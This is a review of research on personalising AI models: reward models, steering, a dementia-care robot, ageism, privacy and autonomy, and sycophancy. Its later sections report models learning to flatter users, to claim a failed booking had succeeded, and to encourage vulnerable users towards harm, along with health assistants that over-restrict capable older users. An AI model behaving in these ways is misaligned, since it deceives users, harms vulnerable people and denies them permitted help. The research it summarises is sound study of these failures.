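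*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions that people had asked, each with a list of what that person wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that avoided them. Without any information about the person, the best reward model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, picked the answer that met the criteria between 72% and 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Adding people's past questions to the input made reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned that history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level.

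A model can pick the answer that suits a stranger because, according to Ma and colleagues, personal criteria partly overlap with what most people want. The answers also differed somewhat in general quality. Human raters scored the preferred ones about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6.

A bigger limitation is that the losing answer was designed to miss one person's criteria rather than to meet someone else's, so the test can't show a crossover, in which two people each prefer the answer fitted to them.

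### Steering a model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can record them while the model handles text that displays a trait, such as warmth, and text that lacks it. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction, v. Adding a multiple of v to the activations, h, while the model writes makes the trait stronger or weaker:

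h′ = h + αv

Here α sets how strongly the model is pushed, and a negative value pushes it the other way. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) describes a chat program with ready-made personalities, such as "charismatic", "humble" and "outgoing", and controls for mixing a custom one.

Steering allows finer adjustment than an instruction to be "fairly warm", and it needs no information about the user except the setting. It requires access to the model's internals, which a company has for its own models and anyone has for models with downloadable weights. It suits broad tendencies better than facts, since a simple warmth control can't give the model the information that a user's daughter handles the banking. A steering direction may also introduce unwanted qualities, so a developer who increases warmth should check whether the answers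 remain accurate. Steering too strongly can make the text incoherent.

### A robot that estimates a stage of dementia

Smaili, Sadikoglu and Senanayake (2026) combine several of these methods in *MEMOR-E*, a four-legged robot for people with Alzheimer's disease. It can walk up to a person and show a medication reminder, a game or a family photograph on a tablet on its head. The aim is to choose supports that fit the person's stage of the disease.

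The design starts with language tasks, such as describing a picture of children stealing biscuits, retelling a story or naming animals. For each task, five versions of a classifier read the transcript and estimate the probability that the speaker has Alzheimer's disease. The software then calculates a "severity index":

severity = w₁ × average probability + w₂ × share of versions that say yes − w₃ × variance

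The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are fixed in advance, and subtracting the variance lowers the index when the five versions give different results. A language model on the robot receives this index and a few statistics about hesitations and vocabulary, but not the transcript. The model picks from a daily reminder, a scheduler, two simple games and memory cues. In one demonstration, an index of 0.72 leads to daily reminders, memory cues and a fruit-matching game, while an index of 0.38 leads to routine reminders, light games and optional help with scheduling.

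The name "severity index" is misleading, because the formula measures the classifiers' confidence that someone has the disease. A person with mild but easily detected symptoms could score higher than someone with advanced disease whose speech was harder to classify.

The best evidence comes from the picture task, which used 309 transcripts from people with Alzheimer's disease and 243 from healthy people. The classifier correctly identified 74% of the Alzheimer's group and 86% of the healthy group. If 100 of 1,000 older users had the disease, it would flag about 74 of them, along with about 130 people who did not have it. This means 36% of the people it flagged would have the disease. That would fall short of the accuracy threshold unless giving people supports they didn't need did very little harm.

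On the other three tasks the classifiers scored 100%, but a language model had written all the "healthy" transcripts. The classifiers may only have learned to tell human transcripts from machine-written ones. Smaili and colleagues don't treat these results as evidence of real-world performance.

The evidence on stages is weaker still. For this part, MEMOR-E's patients were nine fictional personas played by a language model, three at each of three stages. The model answered ten questions in character, and a second language model judged the errors and estimated the stage. Smaili and colleagues used three personas for calibration and tested the other six. The estimate was right for four of the six, and random guessing would do at least that well about 10% of the time.

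Both errors overestimated severity, rating the two mild cases as moderate. Six personas are too few to establish a pattern, but a real system with this bias would give people more support than they need. According to Lawton and Nahemow's theory, too much support could leave them bored and less practised at things they can still do. No trial tested whether the chosen supports helped people with dementia.

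### Elderspeak

Overestimating an impairment can also change how an assistant talks. *Elderspeak* is the simplified and over-familiar speech that people often use with older adults. Speakers may slow down, raise their pitch, call a stranger "sweetie", or ask "are we ready for our bath?" They usually mean well. Some of it looks like good matching, because shorter sentences may help a person with dementia follow, but pet names add nothing to the meaning.

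Williams, Herman and colleagues (2009), in *Elderspeak Communication*, analysed videos of staff caring for 20 nursing home residents with dementia. The estimated probability that a resident would resist care, for example by pushing the carer away, was 0.55 after elderspeak and 0.26 after normal talk. This doesn't prove that elderspeak caused the resistance, since staff may use elderspeak more often with residents who are already upset.

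*A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care* (Williams, Perkhounkova and colleagues, 2017) provided stronger evidence. The trial randomly assigned 13 nursing homes to staff training or a comparison group. The training reduced elderspeak, and residents' resistance to care fell more where elderspeak fell more. That link is a correlation, but together the studies make a fairly good case that patronising speech harms the people it is supposed to help.

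Designers of voice assistants face the same choices about speed and tone as nursing staff, although residents can't push away a voice on a phone quite as they can a member of staff. Mathur and colleagues slowed their assistant's voice by 10% because comprehension of fast speech declines with age. They did not slow it much further because unnaturally slow speech can sound patronising.

An AI assistant may match its style to an adult less reliably when the adult speaks instead of typing. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) gave eight speech models descriptions of a child's style, which was friendlier and more playful, and an adult's style, which was more professional. They asked the models to answer in the style that suited the speaker. When the questions arrived as speech instead of text, the models' success at answering adults in the adult style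 fell by an average of 47 points. Ambilduke and colleagues suspect that training on speech favours a chatty manner. The adult voices ranged from young to elderly, so the drop was not specific to old age, and in ordinary use nobody gives the model a child's style to choose from. Even so, an older woman who speaks because her tremor makes typing difficult might get a more childish answer than if she had typed.

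### Age stereotypes and mistaken profiles

Ambilduke and colleagues also tested whether models apply stereotypes when a speaker's age is irrelevant. The models received speech in a synthetic voice and chose between a continuation that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. An elderly man's voice raised stereotyped choices by about 4 points on average compared with a transcript of the same words. Adding a written statement that the speaker was elderly raised them by a further 20.1 points, while the equivalent statement for younger adults raised them by 9.2.

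Qwen3-Omni, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, could classify 88% of elderly voices correctly, but from the voice alone it chose the stereotype only 53% of the time, close to an even split. With the written label, it did so 85% of the time. A developer who finds no bias in a voice assistant therefore can't assume that it will remain unbiased once a profile says "elderly". A note that the user hears poorly and wants short explanations gives the model useful information and leaves less for it to infer.

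The stories models write show what they assume when a request leaves out details. For *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), Sojib, Hossain and colleagues had three models write 594 stories about everyday subjects such as online banking and making friends. The requests specified an older adult, a younger adult or simply a person. When no age was given, the main character was usually a younger adult. Stories about older adults often centred on loss and familiar routines, with younger characters providing help and sometimes making the decisions. Even cheerful stories sometimes presented an older person's achievement as surprising.

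Researchers call this *benevolent ageism*, a warm attitude that assumes older people are less capable. The study examined stories rather than advice, so it doesn't show how the same models treat a real user. But an assistant with the same assumptions might tell the woman with the letter to ask her daughter when she could deal with it herself. A test for hostile language would miss that, and she might even find the suggestion kind. Sojib and colleagues recommend that evaluators also look at who makes the decisions.

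### The privacy cost of a better profile

MEMOR-E's picture task shows that ordinary speech can reveal signs of Alzheimer's disease. Fillers such as "uh" and "um" made up 6.4% of the text from people with the disease and 5.0% of the text from healthy people, while pauses made up 1.5% and 0.7%. These differences are small, and the classifier relied mostly on other words, but a voice assistant can collect such signals every day. Its operator could estimate the risk of dementia for a user who had only asked about the weather, and even a wrong estimate could continue to affect her.

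Smaili and colleagues limit the exposure by running the models on the robot and passing on summaries instead of transcripts. This is worthwhile protection against leaks, but a numerical estimate of someone's dementia is still sensitive health information. Ambilduke and colleagues take the stricter position that an assistant should adapt its answers to age or gender only when the user explicitly asks.

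That rule may reduce quality less than it first appears to. In a preliminary experiment on PRISM, Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's o3 model predicted a person's choices when given different kinds of information about her. It was right 62.4% of the time with no personal information, 63.3% with demographic facts, 64.0% after working out a persona, and 64.2% with her own statement of how an assistant should answer. The differences are small and come from a sample of the data, but asking her worked about as well as inferring a persona. Combining the persona with her stated requirements and her ratings of what matters in an answer raised accuracy to 66.2%, about two points higher than the persona or her statement alone.

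Some details make a profile much more sensitive without making it much more useful. The instruction "Explain letters in two sentences and put the deadline first" would help the woman with her post and reveal very little if it leaked. Adding that she is 82, lives alone and leaves her banking to her daughter might improve a few more answers, but a fraudster who obtained the profile would then know whom to ring and whom to impersonate.

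## Who decides what fits: the user, the carer or the company?

Every method of fitting an assistant to a person requires someone to decide what counts as a good fit. When the woman with the insurer's letter asks for two sentences, nobody has much reason to overrule her. The decision is harder when a user wants something that may harm him, and when his family, his doctor and the company behind the assistant all have their own ideas about what he needs.

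*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks at how these choices work out for people with cognitive impairment. The study covered 45 people aged 60 or over, of whom 22 had mild impairment, 12 moderate and 11 severe. The researchers interviewed 31 of them directly and, for the other 14, a carer who was either a doctor or a relative. The systems included medical question-answering assistants, memory-training tools, health apps and companion chatbots, and many people used more than one.

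### Five kinds of protection

Meng and colleagues identified five mechanisms in these systems. One, *AI capability constraint*, limits what the system will say. When a man asked whether his dizziness was serious, the system told him that there were many possibilities and that he should contact a doctor. Another, *human oversight embedding*, involves a second person before the user can act. When a man tried to change the time of a reminder, the app required a second person to show their face first.

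*Cognitive engagement maintenance* keeps the user thinking. When one man mislaid his medicine, the assistant asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he slowly worked out the rest himself. *Human-AI relationship regulation* limits long or intimate conversations. One man, who had been using the internet too much, said of the chatbot his doctor recommended, "the robot will actually push me away". *Risk transparency and control* covers warnings, recording notices and permissions, which a carer often manages. After seeing a recording notice, one man no longer dared to say everything.

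The question about the drawer supports the user's own thinking, in line with Lawton and Nahemow's theory. The other four mechanisms mostly reduce danger by restricting the assistant or the user, and many users resented them. The man with the dizziness trusted the cautious answer he got, but complained that the system told him to consult his family about things he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Even the supportive questions could be too much. The man who couldn't change his reminder said the system kept leading him through things step by step when he was already tired, and that this kind of care suffocated him. A woman said that tasks she used to complete alone now took many steps and involved other people.

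Almost all participants with mild impairment, and many with moderate impairment, described such conflicts. Carers and doctors were much more positive about the restrictions. Meng and colleagues conclude that protections people with severe impairment may need can restrict people with mild impairment, and that systems should adjust as a person's condition changes.

The evidence is better for people with mild impairment, who described the restrictions in their own words, than for people with severe impairment, where the case for protection rests on carers' opinions and common sense. Nobody measured whether the face check had ever prevented a mistake. The interview guide prompted participants to talk about refusals, repeated questions and required confirmations, so it isn't surprising that these came up, although Meng and colleagues say the five categories emerged from the data.

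### When nobody complains

The conflicts almost disappeared from accounts of people with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues argue that this doesn't mean anyone resolved them. These users turned to AI less often and for simpler things, such as checking a reminder. Carers pressed the buttons for them and vetted the system's suggestions before acting on any. Some users may have lost the ability to recognise a restriction or object to it; a relative said of one woman, "She just does whatever she's told."

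This is plausible, but the interviews can't establish it. All 11 people with severe impairment were represented only by carers. The researchers also removed or reworded carers' statements about inner feelings that nobody could observe. This was sensible, but it meant that a severely impaired user's unspoken resentment was very unlikely to be recorded. The lack of complaints could therefore reflect either hidden frustration or real contentment. The interviews also took place at one point in time, so they couldn't show whether a person's complaints faded as the illness progressed.

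One 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said that before he was ill he would have been quite angry at such limited information, but now it was "just right for me".

Developers should be careful with satisfaction surveys that combine answers from users and carers. Suppose 50 users with mild impairment fill in their own forms and 40% are satisfied, while carers fill in forms for another 50 users and report that 90% are. Overall satisfaction is 65%. If half of the first group deteriorate and their carers take over the forms, and the two rates stay the same, overall satisfaction rises to 77.5% even though the product has not improved. Researchers could supplement the forms by looking for nonverbal objections, as Williams and colleagues did when they recorded nursing home residents pushing carers away.

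### A request to stop telling the daughter

Suppose a man of 79 with moderate dementia lives alone. His AI assistant reminds him to take his tablets and messages his daughter when he misses a dose. One evening he tells it to stop messaging her.

The argument for doing as he asks is called the *dignity of risk*. Tanis and Lewis, whom Meng and colleagues cite, argue that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and take reasonable risks. Behrens, Van Haitsma and colleagues (2025) write in *Initial Development of the DIGNITY Program* that nursing home staff often disregard the preferences of residents with dementia in the name of safety. *Self-worth systems in aging societies*, a review, warns that routines such as those for medication can keep a person alive while leaving them no meaningful decisions.

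The alerts carry risks too. *Community-engaged intervention mapping for developing the DIGNITY program* lists lost confidence, identity and friendships among the risks that residents face, alongside injury and death. If each message leads to a scolding, the alerts may be damaging the man's relationship with his daughter.

How much weight this deserves depends partly on the tablets. Missing the odd cholesterol tablet does little harm, but missing several doses of a blood thinner could lead to a stroke. It also depends on what he understands. If he doesn't remember missing any doses, he may think he is getting rid of a nuisance, in which case he hasn't really chosen to take a risk.

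*Supported decision-making* addresses this problem by helping him understand the choice and leaving it to him. Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to provide the support they may need to exercise it. *General comment No. 1* (2014), by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, interprets the article strictly, so that a diagnosis, an unwise choice or a failed test of understanding never justifies taking away a person's legal capacity. If others can't establish what he wants after significant efforts, they must act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than their judgement of his best interests. Safeguards must also respect his right to take risks and make mistakes.

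Article 12 places duties on governments, but an assistant could follow the same procedure. It could choose a time of day when the man is alert, explain in short sentences what the messages do, and ask what bothers him about them. It could then offer to write only after two missed doses, or to tell a pharmacist instead, and let him decide. *Home-dwelling persons with dementia's perception on care support* suggests that this is often feasible, since people with dementia could reflect on assistive technology when they had enough time and space. However, *How is autonomy supported for people with dementia* reports that frequent questions about preferences tired some nursing home residents, and one relative said that their mother found peace of mind when somebody else made "an educated guess".

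Under the Committee's reading, the assistant couldn't disregard the man simply because its software had labelled him as having moderate dementia. Nor could it promise to stop the messages and then secretly carry on, because the Committee treats deception by a supporter as a sign of undue influence. The right response is much less clear if he stops the messages on Monday, asks on Tuesday why his daughter hasn't rung about his tablets, and remembers neither conversation on Wednesday. Lawyers still disagree about such cases, and many governments have kept guardianship. In 2025 the Committee was still calling for guardianship to be abolished, as the International Disability Alliance's (2025) collection of its recommendations shows.

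#### Earlier and present wishes

Now suppose the man set up the alerts himself three years ago, when his impairment was mild, and left an instruction to keep them on even if he later complained. *Ethical dilemmas concerning autonomy*, a study of people with dementia who wish to live at home, cites the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that the right to autonomy protects a person's ability to act out of "genuine preference or character". On that view, there is a strong case for following the instruction if he has been careful all his life and this evening's request comes from a passing bad mood.

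However, the man's present self has to live with the alerts, and three years ago he could only guess what dementia would be like. The 69-year-old in Meng and colleagues' study shows how wrong such a guess can be. An assistant that followed his earlier standards would give him more information than he now wants.

The UN Committee supports advance planning, but mainly for times when people may not be able to communicate their wishes, and this man is communicating his. It also holds that the person should decide when an advance instruction takes effect, so a specific instruction would be more useful than a general one. He might write, "If I miss two doses of the blood thinner, tell my daughter, whatever I say that day." An assistant could help him write this while his impairment is mild, and remind him of it later.

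#### Preferences that have shrunk

A wish can be sincere and still result from poor circumstances. Philosophers call such wishes *adaptive preferences*. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are the best-known writers on the subject, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws on both. It argues that besides getting what they appear to want, people need meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, and the ability to refuse and to change their minds.

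Perhaps the daughter has mentioned a care home after every alert. Her father may then prefer to miss his tablets without her knowing, and switching off the alerts would satisfy that preference but leave him just as frightened. One way to find out what he objects to is to improve his options. If he accepts the alerts once his daughter promises to stop talking about care homes, he was objecting to that talk rather than to the alerts.

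This argument is easy to abuse, because anyone can dismiss a sick or poor person's wishes as adaptations. The 69-year-old may have adjusted sensibly to thinking more slowly. His assistant could occasionally offer him a longer answer and see whether he takes it. That would be more respectful than deciding for him that his contentment is false.

#### What the assistant should do

In the case of the missed tablets, these arguments conflict less than they might seem to. The assistant should ask the man what is wrong and offer alternatives. If he still wants the messages to stop and the medicine is low-risk, it should stop them. It should also tell him that it will let his daughter know they are off, since she would otherwise take silence to mean that he was taking his tablets.

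If missed doses could kill him, a specific earlier instruction seems a good enough reason for the assistant to continue, provided it does so openly. Without such an instruction, someone who knows him should talk to him before anything changes, and software shouldn't decide alone. The Committee would presumably still object to anyone overruling him, and better design won't remove that disagreement.

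### What the company gains from its defaults

The man may never face this choice, because the company decides whether the alerts start switched on and who can switch them off. If his daughter pays for the subscription, the company has a reason to suit her. Sending every health question to a doctor may protect the company from blame as well as users from errors. One participant in Meng and colleagues' study wanted only "a general idea" but kept being told to see a doctor.

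*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways providers can gain from tailoring. Users who correct and rate answers do unpaid work for the provider. People can become dependent on a very useful assistant, and a company could exploit that, much as social media companies maximise time on their platforms to sell advertising. Personalisation may also help a product stand out in a crowded market. These incentives are a reason for users not to simply trust a company's defaults, though they don't show that any particular company has behaved badly. The disability convention requires measures relating to legal capacity to be "free of conflict of interest and undue influence" and subject to regular independent review. A company's review of its own settings would not meet that standard.

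Giving everyone the same assistant doesn't avoid the question of who decides what fits. Kirk and colleagues point out that most earlier alignment work relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who followed guidelines written by a few developers. According to *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), a model's default alignment favours some values over others. In the paper's tests, personalisation brought answers closer to users' values across the whole range, but it still served some values less well than others.

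Some of the feared effects of personalisation have not appeared so far. In *Tailored to you*, a randomised trial from Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an assistant about relationships every day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another used a survey about the person, and a third did neither. People felt closer to the assistant as the days passed, but no more so with the personalised versions. Nor did personalisation make them accept impossible suggestions more often in a test of over-reliance.

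After five days, people who had used the version with memory or the one with no personalisation had become less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose assistant used the survey had not. Repeated use may therefore affect a user's friends and relatives more than personalisation does. However, five days is a short time to become dependent on an assistant, and these were paid online participants rather than isolated older people.

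### Harm to others and the limits of tailoring

An assistant can affect people who never chose to use it. A man with failing eyesight might ask for help hiding it when he renews his driving licence. An assistant that helped him would endanger other road users. In less serious cases, a memory feature may store details of a neighbour's illness, or a smart speaker may record a home care worker without their consent.

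Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control over tailoring, in which a lower level can never override a higher one. The law sets the outer limit, and nobody may personalise a model to produce child abuse material or incite genocide. Within that limit, each organisation sets its own rules for behaviour that is legal but contested or risky for society. For example, one developer might allow politically extreme assistants while another allows only more moderate views. Users control the rest, such as reading level, style and what the assistant remembers.

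This works reasonably well for extreme content. It helps less with the missed tablets, because messaging a daughter about them is usually legal, so the decision falls to the company. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that organisations may set their rules partly for profit. Their middle level therefore gives much discretion to a company with an interest in the outcome.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for more personalisation, within limits that depend on who bears the consequences. The paper argues that personalisation can help the minorities whom a pooled reward model serves badly, without making anyone else worse off. Style, tone, length and level of expertise can be tailored because they mainly affect the user. Sensitive topics and vulnerable users require safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information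 and protection from harm must be the same for everybody, whatever users say they want.

Gârbacea's claim that nobody loses depends on the assistant identifying preferences correctly, which even the best reward models for individual users often fail to do. The dividing line is also less clear than it looks. She justifies universal accuracy by its effects on others, but if an assistant falsely tells the woman with the letter that she owes nothing, the error mainly harms that woman. So the framework does protect users from some of their own preferences. Somebody would still have to decide whether the man's alerts fall under Gârbacea's rules for vulnerable users, which allow tailoring with safeguards, or her rules for safety-critical information, which don't allow it.

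### Stated preferences or the standards of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that an assistant is aligned with a person when it satisfies that person's preferences as fully as possible. The paper accepts this aim for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can easily weigh cost against quality. It argues that the aim fails for an assistant that helps someone with many parts of life over many years, because preferences change, conflict and are sometimes incomplete.

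One possible fix is to follow the man's *informed preferences*, meaning what he would want if he knew more. That would help if he had forgotten his missed doses or misunderstood what the tablets do, but not if he knew all the facts and had come to care more about privacy than about living longer. Another option is to add up his earlier and later preferences, but nobody knows how to weight them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an assistant with the standards of its role, as agreed by everyone with a stake in it. A good home helper, for instance, keeps confidences, doesn't lie, and says in advance which dangers she would have to report. By these standards, the man's assistant might keep most missed tablets private and report only a few that it had told him about when he started using it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise accepts that the standards of a role may sometimes override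 preferences.

The standards of a role also affect how to interpret preference data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rater who picks the better of two answers is judging whether it is good of its kind, for example whether it follows the instructions. The choice is therefore weak evidence of what is good for a particular user's life. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that the data stay fixed after collection, while users and the world keep changing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences partly form during interaction, so an assistant may be following a wish it helped to create.

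Gârbacea has a reasonable answer to part of this. She sees unstable preferences as a reason to model each person better, by separating lasting tastes from passing ones. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as the man's instruction to ignore his later complaints, so an assistant that kept the alerts on could still claim to be following his wishes. The two sides differ most when he has never wanted his daughter to know. An assistant that followed his preferences would then stay silent, while one that followed the standards of its role might tell her anyway.

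Appealing to agreed standards doesn't settle who should agree on them. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values, and proposes a minimum that no agreement can breach. For older users, a more ordinary danger is that the people setting the standards all mean well but hardly any of them has dementia. In Meng and colleagues' interviews, carers consistently emphasised safety and oversight, while users with mild impairment emphasised their own judgement. Relatives, doctors and companies might easily agree that a good assistant always tells the family. Meng and colleagues recommend that researchers seek out people with mild impairment, who can still explain what they object to, and involve them in designing the systems they may later depend on.

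## When does fitting the user turn into flattery or manipulation?

Even if everyone agreed on how a good assistant should treat the woman with the insurer's letter, training might still produce one that behaves differently, because developers can only reward what they can measure. A thumbs-up button gives the company a free measure of her approval within seconds, but it is much harder to find out whether she paid her bill on time.

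Suppose the assistant could tell her either that the letter is routine and she needn't worry, or that she owes money and has thirty days to pay. The invented figures below show the share of users who would approve of each answer, and how much it would help them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing to worry about" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| "You owe money, and here is the deadline" | 0.7 | 0.6 |

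Training on approval selects the reassuring answer. An assistant might start by giving the two answers equally often, then be trained with approval as the score and a penalty β of 0.05. The formula for preference training multiplies the odds of reassurance by e^(0.2/0.05), or about 55, so the assistant ends up reassuring people 98% of the time. Average approval rises from 0.80 to 0.90, so a developer who watches only approval will think the assistant has improved, but average benefit falls from 0.40 to 0.21.

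Rewarding benefit as well helps only if it counts for enough. If approval has weight w and benefit has weight 1 − w, reassurance still wins whenever

0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) > 0.7w + 0.6(1 − w)

which is true for any w above two-thirds.

Users often approve of answers that help them. Someone who asks for a soup recipe can taste the soup, and her rating will probably reflect how good it is. Approval and benefit diverge when the user can't judge an answer at the time, or when a helpful answer is unwelcome. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of their interests, which in Lawton's terms means treating comfort as if it were fit.

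### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

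The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the example above, this corresponds to an increase in w, although nobody had decided to reward flattery. OpenAI also saw cases in which stored memory made the problem worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

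The tests before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Because users' approval was part of both the training and the check on it, the check was likely to miss this kind of error.

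OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also pointed out that a single default can't capture every preference among 500 million weekly users. That is an argument for matching, but matching alone wouldn't cure sycophancy, because a user who enjoys hearing that he is right would get an assistant that tells him so more often.

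OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release. Its explanation was an early assessment of its own product and gave no figures for the individual changes, so how much the thumbs-up button contributed is unknown.

### How strongly people reward flattery

People reward agreement less than this episode might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three datasets of human choices between answers. In the dataset with the strongest preference for agreement, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. In the dataset with the weakest preference, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Some of this preference is harmless, because people often favoured answers that agreed with correct claims.

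The data do weaken the simple account that raters teach models to flatter, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude, but training can magnify a modest preference for agreeable answers. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of comparisons in the first collection. If answers differed only in agreeableness, then under the preference formula with β at 0.25, the trained assistant would give the more agreeable answer about 80% of the time. Real answers differ in many other ways, and the study didn't train models on these choices, so the true effect could be much smaller.

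Who does the rating also matters. When a user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, agreeable answers led by 23.4 percentage points in the public's votes on Chatbot Arena, but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection of ratings from annotators in five countries designed to study differences in values. Thumbs-up ratings in an app are probably more like the Chatbot Arena votes.

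AI graders can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained some copies of a small model on rules that emphasised one of 20 such values and others on rules that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages and the second with 36.9%, a gap of 3 points, up from 0.3 after ten steps. The researchers had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to cause problems. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

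Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. In the experiment by Mathur and colleagues, older adults clearly preferred a warm assistant to a blunt one. A developer who makes an assistant warmer because of that result should check that its answers are still accurate.

### Memory and user profiles

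Training is only one source of sycophancy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked whether information about the user adds to it. Thirty-eight American students each sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

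With no information about the user, the models gave such answers between 30% and 73% of the time. A memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The conversations themselves raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

Much of this extra agreement may have had little to do with the particular student. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may have mattered more than the facts in the profile. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. Even unrelated, machine-written conversations raised Llama 4 Scout's agreement rate by 15 points. If an instruction to personalise makes a model flatter everyone more, the model isn't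 adapting to the individual user. Political explanations, however, leaned towards a student's own views only when the model had inferred those views correctly.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an effect that did depend on the person. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to lead a model to agree with a particular fictional user, and gave them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference. Each message was tailored to one user, so other profiles were less relevant to it, but this is still a harmful matching effect.

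The models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement. Without any profile, they did so for 34.2% of these users' messages, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to disagreement.

Some of the trouble comes from how memory software records conversations. Suppose a man tells his assistant that he can safely take ibuprofen with his blood thinner, and the assistant corrects him. The software might store only "believes ibuprofen is safe with his blood thinner". A month later, when he asks what to take for a sore knee, the model is given his mistake without the correction.

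In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of failure with artificial conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. They then asked a related question and counted how often the model adopted the user's error when it would otherwise have answered correctly. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation. When it instead had notes from one of three commercial memory systems, the rate was 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2%, depending on the system. On science and medical questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

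With the worst of those three systems, the rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction. Whether the assistant had been supportive or critical when the user first made the mistake made little difference. Accurate notes also helped models correct their own mistakes. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy, with no loss in the recall of facts, by keeping the assistant's side of the conversation in memory or summarising the whole exchange.

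The assistant's role may matter too. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalisation generally made models more emotionally validating. It made them more independent when they acted as advisers but more accommodating as peers. Personal details also gave models material for excuses. For example, if a man has asked for help eating less sugar and his profile records a recent bereavement, an assistant can easily cite the bereavement as a reason to let him have cake today.

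### Learning whom to manipulate

Flattery can be fairly indiscriminate, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced more selective behavior in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

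In one setting, the user asked for help with a booking but couldn't see that the tool had failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip. In another, the user told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement to give in, the model learned to provide it within a few rounds.

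Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did to 2%. The background notes described these users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. After training, the model encouraged the vulnerable users to do harmful things and gave everyone else sensible advice. The result held even when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible.

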